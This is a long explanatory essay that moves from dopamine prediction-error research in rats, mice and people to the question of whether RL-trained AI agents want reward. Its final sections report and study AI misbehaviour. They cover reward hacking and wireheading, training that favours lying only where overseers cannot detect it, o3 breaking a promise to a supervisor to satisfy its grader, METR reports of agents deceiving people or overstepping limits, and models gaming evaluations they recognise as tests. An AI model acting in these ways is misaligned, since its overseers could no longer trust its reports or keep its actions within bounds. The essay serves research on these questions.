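These recordings do not show that animals learn from the signal, so researchers tested this using an effect called blocking. A rat that already knows that a light predicts food learns nothing about a sound that later accompanies the light, because the food no longer produces a prediction error. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes an experiment in which Steinberg and colleagues stimulated rats' dopamine neurons during this procedure, and the rats learned about the added cue. Stimulation might have worked by making the food seem better rather than by acting as a prediction error, but *Dopamine and learning* (Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes, 2025) reports that a newer study distinguished between the two explanations and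 favoured the prediction error.

Schultz and colleagues noted a limit of their account. The neurons responded the same way to apple as to juice, so the signal does not identify the reward. An animal that learned from this signal alone might learn to approach food when thirsty.

### Rats that work for food they no longer need

A Q-learning agent changes a stored value only after a temporal-difference error. If rats learned the same way, a rat trained to work for food while hungry would keep working after a large meal until it discovered that the food was now worth less. Dayan's *Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2001) discusses experiments by Balleine and colleagues in which rats behaved this way for one action but not for another.

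Researchers trained hungry rats to perform two actions in sequence for a food pellet, then tested them without pellets. Rats that had just eaten their fill of ordinary food performed the first action as often as hungry rats did, but performed the second action, the one just before the food, much less.

In another experiment, all the rats were full during the test, but beforehand some had eaten a few free pellets while hungry and others while full. This time, the rats that had eaten the pellets while full also performed the first action less.

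A table of values explains neither drop. If a pellet is worth 10 and γ = 0.9, the table contains 10 for the second action and 9 for the first. A full stomach does not change those entries. A free pellet does not change them either, because the rat eats it without performing either action. Adding hunger to the state does not help, because the rat has never performed the chain while full, so it has no values for that state.

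The first action makes sense if the rat stores what the chain leads to separately from what a pellet is worth. It can then calculate the action's value when needed, as 0.9 × 10 = 9. The rat keeps using the old worth of 10 until it eats a pellet while full. Eating one might lower the stored worth to 1, which would make the first action worth only 0.9. Psychologists call this revision of the pellet's worth incentive learning.

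The second action needs a different explanation, because it declined without any tasting. Dickinson and Balleine attribute the decline to a separate system that controls natural responses to food and cues for food, and depends directly on the animal's present needs. Dayan models this system with a built-in evaluator that lowers the value of food when the animal is full. A cue can stand in for the food it predicts, and the evaluator contributes more when the delay between them is shorter. This is why only the last action in the chain responds at once.

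Dayan's model therefore keeps the temporal-difference error but adds a second way to evaluate food, along with some knowledge of what each action leads to. The dopamine signal also depends on need. Dudhabhate and Costa report that when researchers devalue a particular food, the dopamine response to it shrinks immediately.

### A salt cue that becomes attractive

In an experiment published in 2013, Robinson and Berridge presented rats with a metal lever shortly before putting an intensely salty solution in their mouths. The rats learned to avoid the lever. The researchers then depleted the rats of sodium, a state the animals had never experienced. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached and gnawed it, although salt that strong had always tasted unpleasant to them.

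*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) explains that laboratory animals and people on modern diets almost never lack sodium. This makes salt useful for such experiments, because researchers can create a need that is new to the animal.

Dayan describes an earlier study by Berridge and Schulkin, who gave rats a bitter and a sour flavour, one mixed with salt and the other with sugar. When the rats needed salt for the first time, they preferred the flavour that had come with salt, even though it was now in plain water. They also reacted to it as if it tasted good.

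An average of past rewards cannot produce this change, because every past encounter with the lever was unpleasant. Multiplying the stored value by the strength of the need only makes it more negative. The homeostatic reward, calculated as the fall in drive, has the right sign. If the drive is the squared distance from the set point, 3 units of salt give a reward of −9 when the body has enough sodium and +9 when it lacks 3 units.

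But the rat has to apply this formula to salt before it has tasted any in its new state. It must therefore remember that the lever predicts salt, and not just something bad. It also needs an inborn rule for how valuable salt is when its body lacks sodium, since it has had no chance to learn one. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* adds a step of this kind, in which the animal uses what it has learned and its current bodily state to recalculate how strongly a cue attracts it.

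Dopamine's role in this is uncertain. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) found that the response of dopamine neurons to the taste of salt depended on the animal's sodium balance. But blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens left the appetite for salt intact, although it affected how much water the animals drank.

### Wanting and liking

Berridge distinguishes "liking" a reward from "wanting" it. Liking is the pleasure of receiving the reward, which researchers assess in rats from facial reactions to tastes. Wanting, or incentive salience, is the power of a reward or its cue to attract the animal. According to *Does Addiction Have A Subject?*, Robinson and Berridge found that manipulating the dopamine circuits that addictive drugs target did not reliably affect pleasure, and they concluded that these circuits produce wanting instead.

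*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) traces the idea to two psychologists. In the 1970s, Bindra proposed that a cue takes on some of the attraction of the reward it predicts. Toates added in the 1980s that this attraction depends on the animal's current state. For example, food tastes better to a hungry animal, and a cue for food attracts it more.

In reinforcement learning, liking most resembles the reward and wanting most resembles the value. But a value is by definition a prediction of reward, so wanting and liking should differ only when the prediction is wrong. Suppose a cue predicts a reward of 2 and the animal enjoys the reward as much as expected. If a drug makes the cue three times as attractive, the animal pursues the reward as if it were worth 6, even though its prediction of 2 is still correct.

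A reward model can describe this by multiplying the learned value, when the animal acts, by a factor that depends on the state of its brain. The animal's behaviour then no longer shows how much reward it expects. A theorist could instead define reward as whatever the dopamine system promotes. Reward would then still be a single number, but it would no longer measure pleasure.

### Effort and the approach to a goal

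Oxford Talks' *Rethinking Reward* points out that boosting dopamine immediately makes animals more willing to work. If dopamine's only role were in learning, the boost would not change behaviour until later occasions.

In *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) looked for this immediate effect in mice that licked a spout in anticipation of water after smelling an odour. On the last day of training, when the mice had nothing more to learn about the odour, they still licked more on trials with a larger dopamine response (an average correlation of 0.33). This could be partly because the mice perceived the odour more clearly on some trials, which might increase both dopamine and licking. However, licking also increased within a quarter of a second after spontaneous dopamine peaks between trials.

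Dopamine alone did not always make animals respond. The spontaneous peaks had no clear effect when a second odour signalled extra water, and in another study, stimulating dopamine neurons during an odour that never led to water did not make mice lick. Hennig and colleagues conclude that the prediction error drives responses directly as well as through learning. Dayan's model already used the error in both ways, partly to explain why a cue for one reward makes animals work faster for a different one.

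Bakhurin, Hughes and colleagues (2025) measured the small movements of mice whose heads were fixed in place. In *Dopamine dynamics during stimulus-reward learning in mice can be explained by performance*, they argue that performance explains the mice's dopamine signals better than learning does.

Dopamine also rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. This is puzzling if dopamine signals prediction errors, because correct values produce no errors. With γ = 0.9, the values of the last four states before a reward might be 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and the error at each step is 0.

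Dudhabhate and Costa describe a simple repair, which is to assume that the animal's value estimates curve upward more steeply near the goal. If each estimate were the cube of the correct value, for example, the last four would be 0.39, 0.53, 0.73 and 1. The errors would then ramp up from 0.09 to 0.12 to 0.17. But ordinary learning would gradually remove such errors, so the model also needs a reason why the estimates stay wrong. Perhaps the brain represents distance too crudely to store the correct values.

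### The dispute over what dopamine signals

In 2022, Jeong, Namboodiri and colleagues proposed that dopamine does not carry a reward prediction error at all. In their model, known as ANCCR, dopamine indicates that an event is worth learning about as a possible cause or consequence. The animal learns by looking back from each reward to see whether a cue came before it. It then converts the result into a prediction using Bayes' rule:

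P(reward after cue) = P(cue before reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

If a cue precedes every reward but only one cue in ten leads to a reward, the backward probability is 1 and the forward probability is 0.1.

In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) tested the model on mice that received water 75% of the time after an odour. When the researchers also gave water at other times without warning, the mice licked less after the odour, and their dopamine response to it fell. When a different odour preceded the extra water, licking did not change and the dopamine response fell less.

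These results conflict with ANCCR and with a simpler measure, the chance of water with the odour minus the chance without it, which is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 in both cases. Temporal-difference learning can explain the results if the time between trials has a value of its own. The response to the odour reflects the jump in value when the odour appears. Water that may come at any moment raises the value of waiting, which makes the jump smaller.

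However, the explanation depends on how the mouse represents the waiting period. A simulated mouse that timed the intervals perfectly showed a weaker response in both cases. Still, Qian and colleagues found that neural networks trained with temporal-difference learning developed representations similar to the one that worked best.

Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, produced evidence for the other side. Their mice heard a short tone before each drop of sugar water, and the groups differed in the time between trials:

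| Time between trials | Trials needed to learn | Trials × time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 88 minutes |

The mice needed about an hour and a half of training whether they received many rewards or few in that time. Mice that had only six trials a day, 60 seconds apart, still learned slowly, so having fewer trials per day did not explain why mice with more widely spaced rewards needed fewer of them. When only half of the tones led to sugar water, which doubled the time between rewards, mice needed 45 rewards instead of 94. The pattern did not hold when trials were an hour apart, as mice then needed 3.6 trials to learn instead of the predicted 1.3.

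Standard temporal-difference models treat the learning rate as a free parameter, so they do not predict this rule. ANCCR predicts it because it updates the link between cue and reward only when a reward arrives. When rewards are further apart, fewer updates cover the same stretch of the past, so each update must have a larger effect. Burke and colleagues could bring a temporal-difference model closer to the data by making its learning rate proportional to the time between rewards, but they consider this addition arbitrary.

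They also found that the dopamine response to the tone appeared after about 25 unrewarded trials, while the drop in dopamine when a reward was missing appeared only after about 107. In the standard theory, both depend on the value of the tone and should develop together.

In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) tested how animals forget. Mice learned that tones A and B each led to sugar water half the time. For one group, the researchers then played only tone A and gave no sugar. These mice stopped responding, but relearned within a few trials once the sugar returned. A second group also heard tone A without sugar, but still received sugar after tone B. These mice relearned A as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40% never did. ANCCR predicts this, because rewards that arrive without A weaken the memory that A comes before reward.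 Suppressing dopamine when the sugar followed B protected the memory.

One alternative explanation is that mice treat training and extinction as separate situations and keep a memory for each. To test this, the researchers first played A alone until the mice stopped responding, then rewarded B in later sessions. The memory of A still weakened, although if this explanation were right, the mice should already have kept that memory separate.

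Evidence from brain circuits favours the prediction error. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) reports that when researchers in Uchida's laboratory at Harvard stimulated certain neurons in the striatum of mice, dopamine neurons responded with a burst followed by a delayed pause. Even in untrained mice, the circuit roughly subtracts the recent past from the present, as the temporal-difference error does. Namboodiri accepts this account of the circuit but says it does not rule out ANCCR, which also compares successive values.

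The dispute is still open, but the two sets of findings challenge different parts of the theory. The circuit study supports the idea that the signal compares one moment with the next. The spacing and forgetting experiments show that the usual update rule does not fully explain when animals learn and how much. Other findings concern what the signal represents. Dudhabhate and Costa cite experiments in which dopamine supported learning without any reward, and suggest that it may signal errors in many kinds of prediction. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (2025) supports this view.

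Even if the prediction-error theory were entirely correct, it would not explain where reward comes from. Daw, a neuroscientist whom Mesa interviewed, says it is still unclear how the brain determines a reward's value in the first place.

### People and the range of rewards

People and animals also adjust to the scale of the rewards on offer. Neurons can fire only so fast, so responding to a reward relative to the alternatives helps them distinguish small differences from noise. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, give the usual formula for this range adaptation:

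adapted reward = (reward − lowest reward on offer) / (highest reward on offer − lowest reward on offer)

The adjustment makes small rewards as easy to learn from as large ones, but it discards the information needed to compare them. Bavard and colleagues demonstrated the cost in 2021 with 800 people, who learned by trial and error which symbol in each pair paid more often. Some pairs paid 10 points or nothing, and others paid 1 point or nothing:

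| Symbol | Average points | Average adapted reward |
|---|---|---|
| 75% chance of 10 | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| 25% chance of 10 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 75% chance of 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 25% chance of 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The researchers then formed new pairs. In one, the first symbol gave a 25% chance of 10 points and had been the worse one in its original pair, while the second gave a 75% chance of 1 point and had been the better one in its original pair. The first symbol was worth more on average, but people picked it only 42% of the time, less often than if they had guessed.

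Molinaro and Collins propose a different explanation, in which people reward themselves for reaching a goal, here choosing the best option available. The reward they learn from is a weighted average:

reward = ω × (1 if the goal is reached, otherwise 0) + (1 − ω) × points

The weight ω (omega) averaged 0.56 in this experiment. Suppose that 10 points have a value of 1 and that people treat every win as reaching the goal. The 25% chance of 10 points is worth 0.25, and the 75% chance of 1 point is worth 0.56 × 0.75 + 0.44 × 0.075, or about 0.45. People would therefore prefer the 1-point symbol, which gives fewer points on average. The weight was higher when the experiment made the goal easier to identify, for example by also showing how many points the other symbol would have given. This may explain why people who learned well at first could make worse choices later.

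Both explanations fit most of the older data, so Molinaro and Collins designed an experiment to distinguish them. Fifty people learned about two sets of three symbols, and the symbols in each set were worth about 14, 50 and 86 points. The middle symbol of the first set often appeared with only the 14-point symbol, so it was often the best choice, while the middle symbol of the second set often appeared with only the 86-point symbol, so it was often the worse one. Range adaptation over each whole set gives both middle symbols the same value, (50 − 14)/(86 − 14) = 0.5.

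When people later chose between the two middle symbols, they picked the first 76% of the time. They also estimated its value at 56 points on average, compared with 39 for the other. Molinaro and Collins had registered this prediction in advance, and a second group of participants behaved the same way.

Range adaptation could still explain the result if people treated each pair as a separate set, because the first symbol would then be at the top of its range and the second at the bottom. To discourage this, the researchers ran a further experiment in which the unavailable symbol and its points stayed on the screen, and the preference remained. The evidence for goal-based reward is weaker across the older studies. In one of them, range adaptation better described 52% of participants, and the goal model better described 45%. The goal model also assumes that people want to choose the best available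 option, without explaining how they come to adopt that goal.

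## Whether an agent trained on reward wants reward

If people want to choose the best option, reward may have helped to produce that goal, but that would not mean they choose the best option in order to get reward. The same distinction applies to trained machines. Reward shapes an agent during training, and the dispute is about whether the agent then aims at reward.

In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner proposed testing whether an agent reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. An agent that does is a "reward optimizer". If the task is eating pizza, a reward optimizer would choose the reward signal that normally follows eating over the pizza itself, while an agent that cares about pizza would choose the pizza. Training scores don't distinguish the two agents, because during training the only way to get the signal is to eat the pizza.

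The policy-gradient agent in the A/B task keeps choosing B after training even without reward, so it is not a reward optimizer. It is harder to tell whether an agent wants reward when the agent can reason about its own training.

### Turner's argument

The argument covers policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. Turner's example is a robot that earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin:

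1. After a high return, the update strengthens whatever computations in the network led to the robot's actions.
2. During training, those computations mostly concern the task. The robot is detecting rubbish and steering its arm, and it is not thinking about its reward.
3. Training therefore strengthens the detecting and the steering. It cannot strengthen an interest in reward that was never active.
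4. If the robot later learns that a button controls its reward, it judges the plan of pressing the button by the motives it already has. Pressing would only train it to press more.
5. A robot that understood this would avoid the button, because a robot that cares about buttons puts away less rubbish.

Turner therefore expects such agents to develop at most a secondary interest in reward. People seem to have such an interest. If they had to choose between pizza without the pleasure and the pleasure without the pizza, Turner expects most would choose the pleasure unless they were very hungry. However, pleasure may not be the same as the brain's reward signal.

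The argument depends mostly on premise 2. An early agent might act on the thought that binning rubbish leads to reward, and training would then strengthen that thought. Turner answers that an agent trained in a blue room might equally act on the thought that binning rubbish leads to blue walls. This shows that thoughts about reward have no special advantage, but an agent could still have them. Language models, for example, are trained on text about reward, and about machines that pursue it, before their reinforcement learning begins. Turner left this case open in 2022 and has since accepted that training could strengthen such thoughts.

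### Accidents, exploration and planning

An agent might also press the button by accident during training. Suppose the designer adds a button to the A/B task, and pressing it gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The agent has one parameter per action, and it presses the button once in 1,000 episodes and otherwise chooses B. With a baseline of 1.8 and a learning rate of 1, the first press raises the button's parameter by about 8.2 and lowers B's by the same amount. The probability of pressing the button rises from 0.1% to 99.99%.

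Turner's remedy is to keep the button away from the agent until it can understand what pressing it would do. But even the agent that constantly presses the button may not want reward. If the designer disconnects the button after training, the agent keeps pressing it and does not look for the reward elsewhere.

Other critics cite theorems showing that reinforcement learning finds the best policy for its reward function. Turner replies that if these theorems applied to real agents, everyone would become a drug addict. Suppose ordinary life gives a reward of 0.4 per step, which is worth 40 at γ = 0.99, and a drug 300 steps away gives a single reward of 1,000. An agent that applied the Bellman equation to every state would value the journey at 1,000 × 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 49, so it would seek the drug. Real agents escape this because the theorems apply only to agents that try everything, and an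 agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

This reply removes the guarantee, but an agent that plans can discover the drug or the button without trying it. What it does then depends on which predictions it uses to choose. Suppose the rubbish robot's reward is the number on a counter, and it can either put away 10 pieces or rewire the counter to show 1,000. It will rewire the counter if it compares predicted readings, but put away the rubbish if it compares predicted amounts of rubbish in the bin, because rewiring adds none. Both kinds of planner could learn from the same rewards and behave identically until rewiring became possible.

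Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans to maximise its reward with unlimited computing power, would seize control of its reward signal, a behaviour called wireheading. But Turner doubts that any real trained system approaches AIXI. Turner also expects the main lessons to hold for planners too, although the agent's design would affect which values develop.

### Selection for high scores

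Training reinforces whatever earns reward, so critics argue that it should eventually favour agents that aim at reward. Suppose the reward function matches the intended task on 95 of 100 training problems and rewards something else on the other five, such as an answer that only looks right. An agent that always does the intended task earns reward on 95 problems, while one that does whatever it expects to be rewarded earns it on all 100.

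Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects as much as earning reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people do not aim above all to do so.

In the example with 100 problems, doing the task doesn't earn the reward on five of them. An agent could earn 100 without aiming at reward if it did the task and learned a separate habit for each of the five exceptions. Five habits may be easy to learn, but with thousands of exceptions, a single rule of doing what earns reward might be easier. Turner concedes a related point about varied training, which is that solving mazes and writing sonnets each strengthen a different skill, but both could strengthen thoughts about reward.

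Even so, a high score doesn't reveal an agent's motive. Mallen and Shlegeris point out in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) that an agent may pursue reward, follow a collection of context-dependent habits or have an almost arbitrary long-term goal, and that all three can produce behaviour that training favours. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal and leads to high-scoring behaviour without unnecessary intermediate reasoning. But several similar goals have the same advantages.

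### Human drives as an innate reward function

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes treats people as reinforcement learners with an innate reward function. This function penalizes pain, rewards eating when hungry, and includes social drives such as the wish to fit in. People learn a value function that approximates this reward, and they use the value function to plan because the reward comes only after they act.

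Reward and learned value can conflict. Suppose a drug would give a reward of 10, but someone who has heard about addiction values taking it at −5. That person refuses the drug, so the reward never corrects the estimate. If they tried it once, a learning rate of 0.5 would move the estimate to −5 + 0.5 × 15 = 2.5, and they would want more. Some people change their own reward function to match their values, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant.

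Byrnes therefore agrees with Turner that a trained agent can refuse reward, but is less confident that it will keep refusing. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes describes how continued learning moves an agent's motives closer to its reward function, until the agent exploits the function's errors. Wireheading is a special case of this exploitation. Stopping the learning early would prevent it, but might leave the agent with motives that fit new situations badly.

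Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world. Such a function cannot distinguish an honest agent from one that lies without getting caught. Suppose an agent has 100 opportunities to gain 1 by lying, and an overseer who can detect lies in 80 of them subtracts 3 for each lie detected. Never lying earns 0, and always lying earns 100 − 240 = −140. Lying only in the 20 cases where the overseer cannot detect it earns 20, so training favours that policy if the agent can tell the cases apart.

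According to Byrnes, human social drives work differently because they also respond to thoughts. Someone may feel rewarded an hour after a conversation, when they realise that a puzzling remark was a compliment. A friend's suffering is unpleasant to think about even when the friend is far away. Some designed rewards, such as curiosity bonuses, also depend on what happens inside the agent. Byrnes believes that the brain's reward system reads some of the brain's own representations, but he has only a partial account of how.

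This view led Byrnes into a dispute with Silver and Sutton, whose 2025 book chapter, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, proposes agents that learn mainly from their own experience. A neural network would turn measurements of the world into a reward suited to the user's goal. If the user wanted to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's feedback would adjust the combination over time.

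Byrnes objects that an agent could earn this reward by attaching the step counter to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise. If the user's feedback counts toward the reward, the agent could force the user to give good feedback. Adjusting the weights on a hundred measurements does not help if every combination rewards something harmful. Silver had suggested in an interview that a system would change course once it noticed people's distress, but also said much research remained.

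The objection assumes that the agent will pursue its reward by means it never used in training. If Turner is right, an agent trained when it could not coerce anyone might have come to care about the user's fitness instead of its reward. Byrnes sees no reason to expect that an agent's motives will differ from the reward function in a way that happens to be good for people. In Byrnes's view, people are mostly kind because their innate reward function includes social drives, and nobody yet knows how to write those drives into a program.

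### Three accounts of what reward is in a mind

Byrnes assumes that human reward is innate. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, compares this view, called nativism, with two others.

Nativists identify reward with innate signals from things such as high-calorie food, sex and bodily harm. They can explain new goals, such as money, as learned predictions of those things. But on this view, science and love are only means to innate rewards. And if people aim at the signal itself, the best possible life is one spent pressing a button that produces it. De Font-Reaulx points out that people regard similar behaviour, such as compulsive scrolling, as a disorder and can resist it on reflection.

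The wireheading objection applies only if people aim at the reward signal itself. Byrnes thinks that reward signals are innate but that people plan according to learned values, which can lead them to refuse to press a button that triggers reward. A nativist can therefore hold that innate reward signals shape what people learn to value, without claiming that people want the signals.

On the goal-based view, reward is the satisfaction of goals a person has acquired. *The Evaluative Mind* (Haas, 2023) describes Juechems and Summerfield's 2019 suggestion that people develop cognitive set points, such as getting married or going to graduate school, and that reward comes from calculating the distance to them. A student who has to pass eight courses starts at a distance of eight. Passing one course reduces the distance to seven, which gives a reward of 1. Pressing a pleasure button gives no reward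 because it doesn't change the distance.

But the brain can calculate the distance only from its beliefs. A student who wrongly came to believe they had completed all eight courses would receive the full reward, so self-deception could produce reward just as the button does. The goal-based view also has difficulty explaining where goals come from. Learning a new goal seems to require already having something to optimise, which on this view must be another goal. De Font-Reaulx calls this a regress. Innate drives could end it, and Haas presents the set points as a possible addition to evolved mechanisms for food and water. The goal of graduating would then begin as a means to something else, as it does on the nativist view.

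De Font-Reaulx instead proposes evidentialism, the view that the mind tries to track a hidden quantity called basic value. Reward signals are evidence about basic value, just as signals from the retina are evidence about distance. In the formal model, an unknown parameter θ fixes the basic value of each step, and the agent uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about θ after each observation.

Suppose someone thinks a doughnut's basic value is equally likely to be 10 or 2, which gives an expected value of 6. A strong reward signal has a probability of 0.9 if the true value is 10 and 0.3 if it is 2. After the signal, the probability of 10 rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75, and the expected value rises to 8. If the person knows that an electrode produced the signal, the signal was equally likely under either value, so the expected value stays at 6. An agent that reasons this way gains nothing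 from wireheading, which would only give it misleading evidence.

That protection comes from knowing the source of the signal. De Font-Reaulx shows that ordinary temporal-difference learning, which doesn't use Bayes' rule, also finds the right values if the signal equals basic value on average. But the ordinary update raises its estimate whether the signal comes from an electrode or a doughnut. People with addictions often know what produces their reward signals and still crave the drug, so at least some human learning does not discount signals known to be artificially produced.

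Evidentialists explain new goals as new estimates of basic value, a target that never changes. Someone who reads that a doughnut contains 600 calories may want it less before tasting it again. This account avoids the regress but does little to explain what basic value is. De Font-Reaulx defines it by its role, as the quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size, and says it need not correspond to anything in the world. For example, someone might organise their life around holiness even if nothing is holy.

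The definition is so loose that a theorist could choose a basic value to fit almost any behaviour. It also makes it hard to say when a signal is misleading. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of a sweet taste when the true target is healthy eating, but a critic could answer that the target is sweetness, not health. The theory does predict the calorie label's immediate effect, but a planner with fixed goals that include health would respond in the same way.

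### Reward as what makes something a desire

Philosophers have also used reward to define desire. A common theory instead holds that to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about. Warren Quinn objected with the case of a man who turns on every radio he sees, but doesn't enjoy it and can give no reason for it. The man has the disposition but does not seem to want the radios on.

In their reward theory of desire, Arpaly and Schroeder hold that a person desires something for its own sake if their reward system treats it as a reward, meaning that it triggers reinforcement learning. Their example is Juan, an inexperienced dancer whose partner smiles after he makes a good step. If the smile produces a positive learning signal, Juan wants the smile, or something it stands for, such as approval, but he does not have to want the learning signal itself.

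Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, accepts this approach but ties desire to the reward a person expects, where Arpaly and Schroeder tie it to the reward received. The two can differ widely. Marge has never tasted frog legs and finds the thought disgusting, but loves them when she tries them to please a host. With invented numbers, her case and that of a drug user look like this:

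| | Expected reward | Received reward | Desire if received reward counts | Desire if expected reward counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marge, before her first bite | −5 | 8 | Strong | None |
| Long-term drug user | 8 | 2 | Weak | Strong |

Defining desire by received reward seems to imply that Marge wanted frog legs all along. Pober's version, which identifies desires with predictions of reward, avoids this and fits the fact that people pursue things before any reward arrives. The choice of definition also affects moral responsibility. Arpaly and Schroeder argue that addiction can reduce blame because it distorts a person's predictions of reward without changing their real desires. That argument fails if the predictions are the desires.

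### Evidence from language models

Language models have made it possible to test whether an agent trained on reward wants reward, because researchers can change what a model believes about its reward. Many models already exploit flaws in their scoring, which developers call reward hacking, but this does not show that they want reward. A model may skip difficult software tests out of habit, without considering how it is scored. A model that does aim for a high score may also behave well, because good behaviour earns one.

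In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measure how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, the process that scores its answers. They fine-tune two copies of the model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, because a capable model might disbelieve a preference stated in the prompt or recognise a test. One copy learns that the grader rewards a certain style of code and the developer prefers the opposite. The other learns the reverse.

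The score is how often the first copy uses that style minus how often the second does, in percentage points. A model that ignores both preferences scores 0, one that always follows the grader scores 100, and one that always follows the developer scores −100. Setting the grader against the developer helps to rule out other explanations, which the companion article *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) describes. If the documents mentioned only the grader, the model might infer that users want the same style, or use it only because it had just read so much about it.

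The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed for its task:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
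| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding tests, the model also tended to favour the grader more as training went on. When the documents described conflicts between users, developers and a fictional EU law, the gaps changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more obedient to every authority. The method also gave sensible results on models with known tendencies. In an open OpenAI model that other researchers had trained to hack its rewards, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model.

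These results are strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend on what it believes earns reward. They do not show that the model values reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues say their measure cannot distinguish this from seeking the grader's approval for another purpose, such as avoiding modification. The late version may also have absorbed claims about graders more readily, or learned to treat the grader as the authority on what its task is.

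The late version comes close to Turner's test in one respect. When it believed that the grader rewards honesty and the developer wants the task done, it kept its promise, and so gave up the task, 91% of the time. But the documents may also have made honesty more prominent in general. In the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its original level.

A model's written reasoning is a less reliable guide to whether it wants reward. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted to satisfy it in 39% to 42%. When one late version was asked for an odd number, it noticed a stray note about a grader that rewarded even numbers and answered 4. It may have wanted the grader's approval, or it may have concluded that the note contained its real instructions.

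Evidence from agents at work is more realistic but harder to interpret. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in June that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete the task or appear to complete it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power. Either a desire for high scores or a strong drive to finish tasks could explain this pattern.

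In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a security incident involving OpenAI agents and found that they seemed interested mainly in how their scoring worked and less in stealing answers. Greenblatt's summary of the same title (2026) adds that some agents gave other reasons and that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The agents may have valued the score itself, wanted to pass a task that many of them could not complete as intended, or joined in because others were already working on the problem.

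Asking a model why it wants a high score, or testing its honesty when a lie would protect some other goal, becomes less informative as models reason more about oversight. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) warns that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. OpenAI reports that by the end of o3's reinforcement learning, its reasoning about oversight was sometimes so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether the model believed it was in training. Some models also recognised a test correctly but misjudged which behaviour would earn reward. A model that wants a high score can therefore act in a way that lowers its score, and an observer who sees only the action may conclude that the model wants something else.
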